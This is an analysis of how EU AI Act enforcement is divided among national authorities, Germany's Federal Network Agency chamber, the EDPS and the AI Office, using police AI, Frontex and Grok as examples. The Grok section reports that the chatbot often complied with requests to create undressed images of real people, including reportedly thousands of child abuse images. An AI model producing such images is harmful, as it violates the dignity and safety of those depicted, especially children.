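Market surveillance must not affect the independence of courts or interfere with their work when they act "in their judicial capacity". If a judge uses software to search case law, the authority can examine how the software works and order its provider to correct it, but it cannot review the judgment or tell the judge how much weight to give the results. The German law sets a similar limit for police work, although the Act does not expressly require one. The chamber cannot review whether the legal conditions for ordering a particular face search were met, or how the police used the system in that case.

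Under Article 78(3), when a law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority has itself developed a system listed in points 1, 6 or 7, the technical documentation stays on its premises. The market surveillance authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the appropriate security clearance may read either, so an authority without such staff cannot use this right. If the police bought the system, the vendor is normally the provider and must supply the documentation in the ordinary way.

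Article 78(3) also bars authorities from exchanging sensitive operational data. If disclosing other confidential information would endanger public and national security, they must first consult the authority that supplied it and the police force concerned. These restrictions make it harder for authorities in two countries to compare their findings on the same product. However, Recital 159 calls for the authority responsible for police biometrics to have access to all personal data that the system processes. A police force can therefore insist on security precautions, but it cannot refuse an inspection on grounds of secrecy alone.

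The same authority may also examine a biometric system before the police start using it, because Article 43 gives any required outside assessment to the market surveillance authority instead of a private testing body. This keeps sensitive details away from private companies, but the authority may later have to rule against a system it approved. The police may also face weaker financial penalties than a company would, because each member state decides how far public authorities can be fined.

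### Germany's independent chamber

The conditions in paragraph 8 come from Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police. The members of an authority must act with complete independence and take no instructions. They need relevant experience, particularly in data protection, and serve for at least four years. The state may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The authority must have sufficient resources, a separate public budget and its own staff, who answer only to its members.

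To meet these conditions, Germany created an AI market surveillance chamber inside the Federal Network Agency. Its members are the agency's president and two vice-presidents, and they decide by majority. The law forbids them to seek or accept instructions in this role. The chamber uses the agency's staff and resources, but employees answer only to the chamber's members while working for it. The chamber reports to the Bundestag every year, starting with a report covering 2026.

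The law therefore formally meets the ban on instructions. It is weaker on resources, since the chamber relies on the agency's. The chamber's members hold their seats because they run the agency, not because they know data protection. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the Left party doubted that a chamber with the same leadership as the agency could be independent enough. The Greens wanted to move it to a separate independent body. The Bundesrat had earlier asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities, to avoid proceedings against Germany for breaking EU law. The government answered that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met all four articles.

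The government reads "authority" broadly, so that a unit within a larger agency can qualify if nobody can instruct or supervise it. It modelled the chamber on the agency's existing ruling chambers. The government's argument is plausible for the unit itself, but the shared leadership is a more serious problem, because the chamber's members may depend on a ministry in their other work and hesitate to offend it. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether such an arrangement is enough.

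The chamber is not responsible for most German policing, which belongs to the states. The first draft also gave the agency power over state police. The conference of German data protection authorities (DSK) objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) that this violated the constitution. Under the final law, authorities under state law supervise the AI systems that state bodies develop or use. These authorities must also meet the conditions of paragraph 8. A face search system used by every state force and the federal police could therefore have 17 supervisors. The government acknowledged that differing assessments could cause legal uncertainty and that delays could impede police work. It relies on a coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency, but the centre can only advise the states. The government estimates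 that the whole law will cost states and municipalities about €33 million a year.

Germany's arrangement for federal tax authorities is more doubtful. The Federal Network Agency needs the Finance Ministry's agreement to enforce the Act against them. If the two do not agree by a deadline the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case. The government says the ministry must then act independently and impartially, as the Act requires, but it would be judging offices under its own control.

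The law requires a first evaluation of all these arrangements by the end of January 2028. The high-risk duties for police and credit systems will then have applied for less than two months, so there will be little evidence of how the special authorities perform. A second evaluation is due by July 2029.

### The dispute over data protection authorities

Germany's data protection authorities had expected to supervise police AI. Their conference, DSK (2024), argued that they had the expertise, the independence and working procedures for cooperation. They would also keep checking these systems under data protection law in any case. When the government preferred the Federal Network Agency, the state data protection authorities called the plan a massive weakening of fundamental rights (*Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden*, 2025).

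The DSK also argued that "any other authority" in paragraph 8 means an authority that already enforces the police data protection directive in countries where the general data protection authority does not. It cites recital 159, which refers to powers that the directive has already conferred on the market surveillance authorities. The recital fits this reading better than the article does. Paragraph 8 separately names the authorities competent under the directive, so the DSK's reading would leave the words "any other authority" with almost no purpose. Germany was probably free to choose another body, provided it is independent enough.

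The government's practical reasons are less convincing. It argued that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, that several authorities might interpret the Act differently, and that they would compete for scarce AI specialists. The Federal Network Agency has experience of market surveillance, but data protection authorities must still examine the same police systems, so both the agency and the data protection authorities need specialists anyway. The federal data protection commissioner's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (BfDI, 2026) calls the claim that data protection authorities lack experience a problematic generalisation. It adds that protecting fundamental rights is part of the Act's purpose, and that the Act itself takes the independence of data protection authorities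 as its standard for the most sensitive systems.

She also asked for binding rules on cooperation. In a 2023 case about Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that an authority that has to consider data protection law must cooperate with the responsible data protection authority. She proposed that data protection authorities take part in complex cases and write guidelines that would bind market surveillance authorities. The government's bill required market surveillance authorities to involve data protection authorities only where the latter's responsibilities are affected. The Bundestag committee rejected a motion by the Greens that included her proposal for binding guidelines.

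The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) raised similar concerns at EU level. In their 2021 joint opinion, they asked for data protection authorities to become the national supervisors for the whole Act. Lawmakers guaranteed these authorities a place only in paragraph 8, as one of the options. For other high-risk systems, Article 74 does not require the market surveillance authority to consult data protection authorities. The commissioner also cites the two bodies' 2026 joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus for the view that data protection authorities should interpret the rule allowing providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find bias.

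The best argument against giving the data protection authorities more work is their enforcement record. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou point out that they already struggle to enforce general data protection law and have so far done little to enforce the police directive. This weakness is serious because the police directive covers the field where paragraph 8 would use them. But a new chamber has no record, and it also needs money. The AfD, which opposed the German law as bureaucratic, put the Federal Network Agency's additional staff for all its work under the Act at 43 posts.

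### An EU agency's border system

Finally, suppose Frontex, the EU's border agency, uses AI to estimate which travellers are likely to enter the EU illegally. No member state supervises Frontex. Under Article 74(9), its market surveillance authority is the EDPS, which already enforces data protection law against EU institutions.

The EDPS has a broader role than national data protection authorities because paragraph 9 covers AI systems used by EU bodies, whatever their purpose. If Frontex screened job applicants with AI, the EDPS would supervise that too. It also supervises the ECB's own AI systems, while national authorities send the ECB their findings about banks. The only exception is the Court of Justice "acting in its judicial capacity", so software that helps its judges decide cases is exempt but its recruitment software is not. Under recital 156, supervision should not prevent other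 bodies from working independently where EU law requires them to be independent.

Article 100 allows the EDPS to fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other infringements. The limits for companies are far higher. Before imposing a fine, the EDPS must hear the institution and consider factors including its annual budget. The fine must not prevent the institution from operating effectively. The money goes into the EU's general budget, which funds most institutions, so an order to stop using a system is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine. The EDPS set up an AI unit in 2024 to prepare for its new role. Like its national counterparts, the EDPS needs staff with security clearance to read the documentation when an agency has developed its own policing or border system.

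It is less clear which authority supervises an agency's suppliers. Paragraph 9 makes the EDPS the authority for EU institutions, and Article 100 provides for fines only against those institutions. If Frontex bought its system from a French company and the design was faulty, the EDPS could order Frontex to stop using the system, but a French authority would probably have to make the company correct it.

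A similar question arises with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and, since July 2026, has been the sole supervisor of certain AI systems. In their 2026 opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS asked lawmakers to ensure that this new role did not overlap with the EDPS's supervision of EU institutions. The European Commission's consolidated text shows that the Digital Omnibus left paragraph 9 unchanged, with no exception for systems that the AI Office supervises. The most natural reading is that the AI Office supervises the company that provides such a system and the EDPS supervises the agency that uses it. This works if Frontex has used a good system badly, but less well if it has adapted a general assistant for border checks, because the two authorities may then disagree about whether the fault lies in the assistant or in the changes.

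## A chatbot on a large platform: how authorities divide the work

The AI Office's exclusive role matters most for general chatbots. One example is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has been built into X, a social network in the same corporate group, since 2024. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to edit photographs so that the people in them appeared undressed, and it often did. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images among the results at 23,000 or more.

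### What authorities have done about Grok

The EU's response so far rests on a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. X is a designated "very large online platform" (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026), so Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require it to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had met these duties when it added Grok. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a special risk report before adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

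The investigation was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one classifies the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". French prosecutors are also looking at the affair. They suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites.

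The AI Act played no part in this because it did not ban such images until 2 December 2026. Under the new ban, the AI Office can punish xAI only for what Grok does now, not for what it did last winter. The ban covers general chatbots as well as specialised "nudify" apps, unless the provider has adequate safeguards (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). In June, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported that Grok was still generating sexualised images of famous women.

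On the day the ban began, the Commission sent information requests to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudify apps on their services. These requests also rest on the DSA, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, which mentions no investigation under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

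In August 2026, the Commission also sent information requests to providers of general-purpose AI models. Those requests concern providers' duties for the models themselves, which the Commission enforces under Articles 88 to 94. They are not market surveillance, and Articles 74 and 75 do not apply to them.

### From shared to exclusive supervision

The original Article 75 already gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. xAI develops both the Grok model and the chatbot, so the AI Office would have had these powers over the chatbot. But the article did not explicitly remove national authorities' powers or mention platforms, so a national authority could have argued that it was free to investigate Grok as well.

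The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" on two grounds. The first covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group), developed the underlying model. The second covers any system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Grok in X meets both, while the separate Grok app meets only the first, which is enough. Vergnolle's question of whether each of Grok's three variants belongs to X's service therefore makes little difference under the AI Act, though it is important under the DSA.

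Köver writes that national authorities enforce the bans and that the AI Office only coordinates. This is true of a typical nudify app, whose maker usually uses someone else's open model, but not of Grok.

The first ground has four exceptions, which leave these systems to national authorities:

- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
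- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
- systems for the administration of justice.

The third exception is poorly worded. Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, so if the condition applied to all three groups, the exception would never cover a police force. Lawmakers presumably meant the condition to apply only to financial institutions. The fourth exception does not cover systems for influencing elections, although Annex III lists them in the same point as systems for the courts. If a model maker itself offers a system for influencing elections, the AI Office supervises it.

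As the paragraph is structured, the second ground has no exceptions. This could matter beyond social networks, because the Commission has now designated ChatGPT under the DSA, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. A company could argue that one of the four exceptions puts a particular use of ChatGPT outside the AI Office's authority, and the AI Office could reply that the exceptions don't apply to designated services.

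### The provider in Brussels, the employer at home

The AI Office's exclusive power always covers the provider, but covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. The table shows how this divides the work between authorities.

| System | Authority for the provider | Authority for the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok in X | AI Office | AI Office, because X and xAI belong together |
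| An independent company's chatbot, built into X | AI Office | National authority, because X is a separate undertaking |
| A model maker's own recruitment chatbot, used by a supermarket chain | AI Office | National authority |
| A recruitment tool that an independent company builds on someone else's model | National authority | National authority |

Suppose the supermarket chain's chatbot gives older applicants low scores. With the earlier recruitment tool, a single authority could compare the provider's code with the employers' settings and find the rule responsible. Here, the AI Office would examine the chatbot and the national authority would examine the supermarket's instructions to it. Each could conclude that the fault lay in the part the other had examined.

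The division also depends on how the provider markets the chatbot. If the provider sells a general assistant not intended for recruitment, and the supermarket starts using it to rank applicants, Article 25 can make the supermarket the provider of a new high-risk system. Because the supermarket did not develop the model, the first ground no longer applies, and the national authority would supervise the supermarket as both provider and deployer. A model maker can therefore influence which authority is responsible through its terms of use.

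A person who uses Grok to make a fake nude image of a neighbour is not a deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Market surveillance authorities cannot act against that person, but the police may be able to.

### How a case moves between authorities

If a teacher in Munich discovers in January 2027 that Grok still makes nude images of her from a school photograph, she can complain directly to the AI Office through its online tool for systems within its remit. The Commission says people can also enforce the bans in court, but the Act contains no private right of action, so her claim would probably need a basis in national law.

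If she complains to Germany's Federal Network Agency instead, the agency cannot investigate xAI itself, but it can ask the AI Office to do so under Article 75(2a). The request must name the company, describe the facts, cite the provisions the company has allegedly infringed and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. It must go through the country's single point of contact, which in Germany is the agency itself. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and answer within four months of receiving it.

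The answer only has to cover whether the AI Office intends to use its powers and, if not, why. No deadline applies to a decision on Grok itself, whereas the Commission must decide on a disputed national ban by a fixed deadline.

Before the AI Office bans or restricts Grok, Article 75(1d) requires it to notify the national authority for each market concerned. The national authorities have no veto, and the AI Office must consult them only "where appropriate". They must help with inspections on their territory, and they accompany the AI Office when it needs access to a public authority's data or AI system. If a high-risk system within the AI Office's remit causes a serious incident, the provider reports it to the AI Office, which informs the authority in the provider's country.

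Under Article 75(3), a national authority can also ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. This would help when investigating the independent company in the last row of the table, which may know little about the model it bought. But the authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself, and the rule is of little use before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

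Article 74 also provides for two looser forms of cooperation between national authorities and the Commission. Paragraph 11 lets them propose joint investigations, which the AI Office coordinates. These investigations concern categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states, so the provision does not clearly cover nudify apps, which the Act prohibits. Paragraph 2 requires national authorities to report to the Commission every year on the prohibited practices they found and the action they took. They must also pass on any information that may interest competition authorities.

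The authorities keep in day-to-day contact through a standing sub-group of the European AI Board, which has one representative per member state. The Market Surveillance Regulation provides for such groups in other product fields, where inspectors compare cases and plan joint checks. The sub-group cannot settle disputes, because the Board only advises and coordinates (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

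Under the original Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights could demand documents from a company directly. Since July 2026, they have had to send a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents from the company if it does not already have them. Companies now deal with one authority instead of several, but an equality body may have to wait if the market surveillance authority has other priorities. The wait could be longer if the AI Office supervises the provider, since the request may then have to pass through two authorities.

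### Stronger tools for the AI Office

The AI Office has had its new powers since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. It has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority and several more, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* and the articles after it.

| Subject | National authority | AI Office |
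|---|---|---|
| Documents, data sets, source code | Demands them under national procedure | Asks by simple request or orders by decision |
| Access to the running system | No express power | Can order access and explanations |
| Preservation of data | No express power | Can order a company to keep data and documents |
| Cost of the investigation | Recovers it if national law allows and the company broke the rules | Can recover all of it if the company broke the rules |
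| Pressure to comply | Fines, and other penalties under national law | Fines, daily penalties of up to 5% of turnover, binding commitments |

A company may decline a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers with false or misleading information. It must comply with a decision, though it can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice. The AI Office can use either a request or a decision to seek source code. Article 75a refers back to Article 74(13), so the AI Office presumably has to meet the same conditions as a national authority before it can insist on seeing the code.

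Those conditions cover only high-risk systems, and making nude images does not in itself make a chatbot high-risk. The AI Office will therefore probably rely on its power to order access to Grok and explanations of how it works. It could test whether Grok's filters stop the prompts that worked last winter, and ask xAI's engineers why any still work. An order to preserve data would bar the company from deleting the logs in the meantime. The authority investigating the recruitment tool had neither of these powers.

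AI Office staff can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. If national law requires a court's permission to enter, the court may check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

The AI Office may use the information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Commission is also investigating Grok under the DSA, but on a strict reading it could not use xAI's answers from the AI Act file in that investigation without requesting them again under the DSA.

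The Commission is still writing the detailed rules for these proceedings. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's rules on limitation periods and on a company's access to the file. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, wants better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and time limits that treat the parties equally. Protecting third parties seems the more important point, because much of the evidence about a chatbot's safeguards is likely to come from former employees and outside researchers, who may stay silent if the company can identify them from the file.

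### How ready the authorities are

On 18 March 2026, Marcelin, writing for the European Parliament's research service, counted eight single points of contact on the Commission's list. The list had not grown by late July.

The eight countries' choices vary widely. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre, Ireland a government minister and Spain a new agency for AI. Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovenia chose communications regulators, and Luxembourg its data protection commission.

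The list is an imperfect measure of readiness. In June, an official at Luxembourg's commission told Soares that the commission could not enforce the Act until parliament passed a national law. She named Denmark as one of the few countries that had such a law, but Denmark was still not on the list in late July, days before Article 74 began to apply. A Danish authority could therefore have had powers under Danish law but no notified contact point for sending requests to the AI Office.

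Other counts measure different things. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, as of 17 June nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that oversees testing bodies, twelve had made some progress, and six had named neither. By 25 November, only Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no authority to enforce the ban on AI nudification tools, according to a press release from Green members of the European Parliament (Grüne, 2026). The Greens and their allies, 81 members in all, called on the Commission to enforce the ban actively instead of waiting for complaints. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Belgium intends to use its telecommunications regulator, but that its parliament has set no date for the vote.

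*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, gives a much higher number. This is compatible with the other figures if it includes the many sector authorities that check machines, toys and medical devices. It also suggests that the EU is short of authorities with the staff and legal powers to deal with AI, not of authorities in general.

Köver confirms that Germany's Federal Network Agency has received its 40 or so new posts. For the AI Office, however, the European Parliament says only that the Commission will provide adequate staff, money and technical resources. The AI Office will need specialists who can test the most capable chatbots, and the companies it supervises are trying to hire the same people.

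### Is central enforcement the answer?

Article 74(10) requires member states to "facilitate coordination" between market surveillance authorities and other national bodies that oversee laws relevant to high-risk systems. In the supermarket case, these bodies could include the data protection authority, the equality body and the labour inspectorate. Critics object that the paragraph does not explain how to coordinate. It does not specify who leads, what they must share or by when. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) describes cooperation across sectors and borders as a problem with no easy solution.

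The criticism is largely justified. Article 75 lists what a request must contain and sets deadlines of four months and 30 days. Lawmakers could have set a similar deadline for national authorities to answer one another without changing any country's administration. In defence of the paragraph, the 27 countries organise their administrations differently, and a detailed EU procedure might fit few of them. Germany, for instance, has a coordination centre for this purpose.

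In 2025 the Commission proposed centralising enforcement by giving the AI Office oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large platforms. This has advantages for a system like Grok, which works the same way in every member state, so 27 investigations would mostly repeat each other. The AI Office also supervises the model underneath Grok, and it can act for people in Austria, Belgium and Croatia, who have no national authority to turn to. Article 75 also avoids a problem in EU data protection law, which can leave a small country responsible for a global company because the authority where the company has its main establishment usually leads cross-border cases.

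The main argument against centralising is that enforcement then depends on one body. If the AI Office is slow, a national authority cannot step in, even in an urgent case. One inconclusive example is the Commission's DSA investigation into Grok, which has run for more than ten months without a final decision, although there is little doubt that child sexual abuse images are illegal. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which negotiates with foreign governments on trade and other matters. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA, and the same pressure could affect AI Act cases against American companies. The authorities that check police AI must by law be completely independent, but the AI Office does not have to meet that standard.

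On balance, central supervision seems right for Grok, provided the AI Office gets enough staff and uses its powers. A rule allowing national authorities to take temporary measures in urgent cases would have reduced the risk of delay. But centralisation does little to help the supermarket's job applicants, because a national authority still supervises the supermarket, or the victims of a small nudify app built on an open model. The Lithuanian regulator told Soares in June that the division of responsibilities with the AI Office was "not yet fully defined". The amended Article 75 now defines it for providers like xAI, but when a case involves both a model maker and an employer, two authorities will still have to agree on what went wrong.
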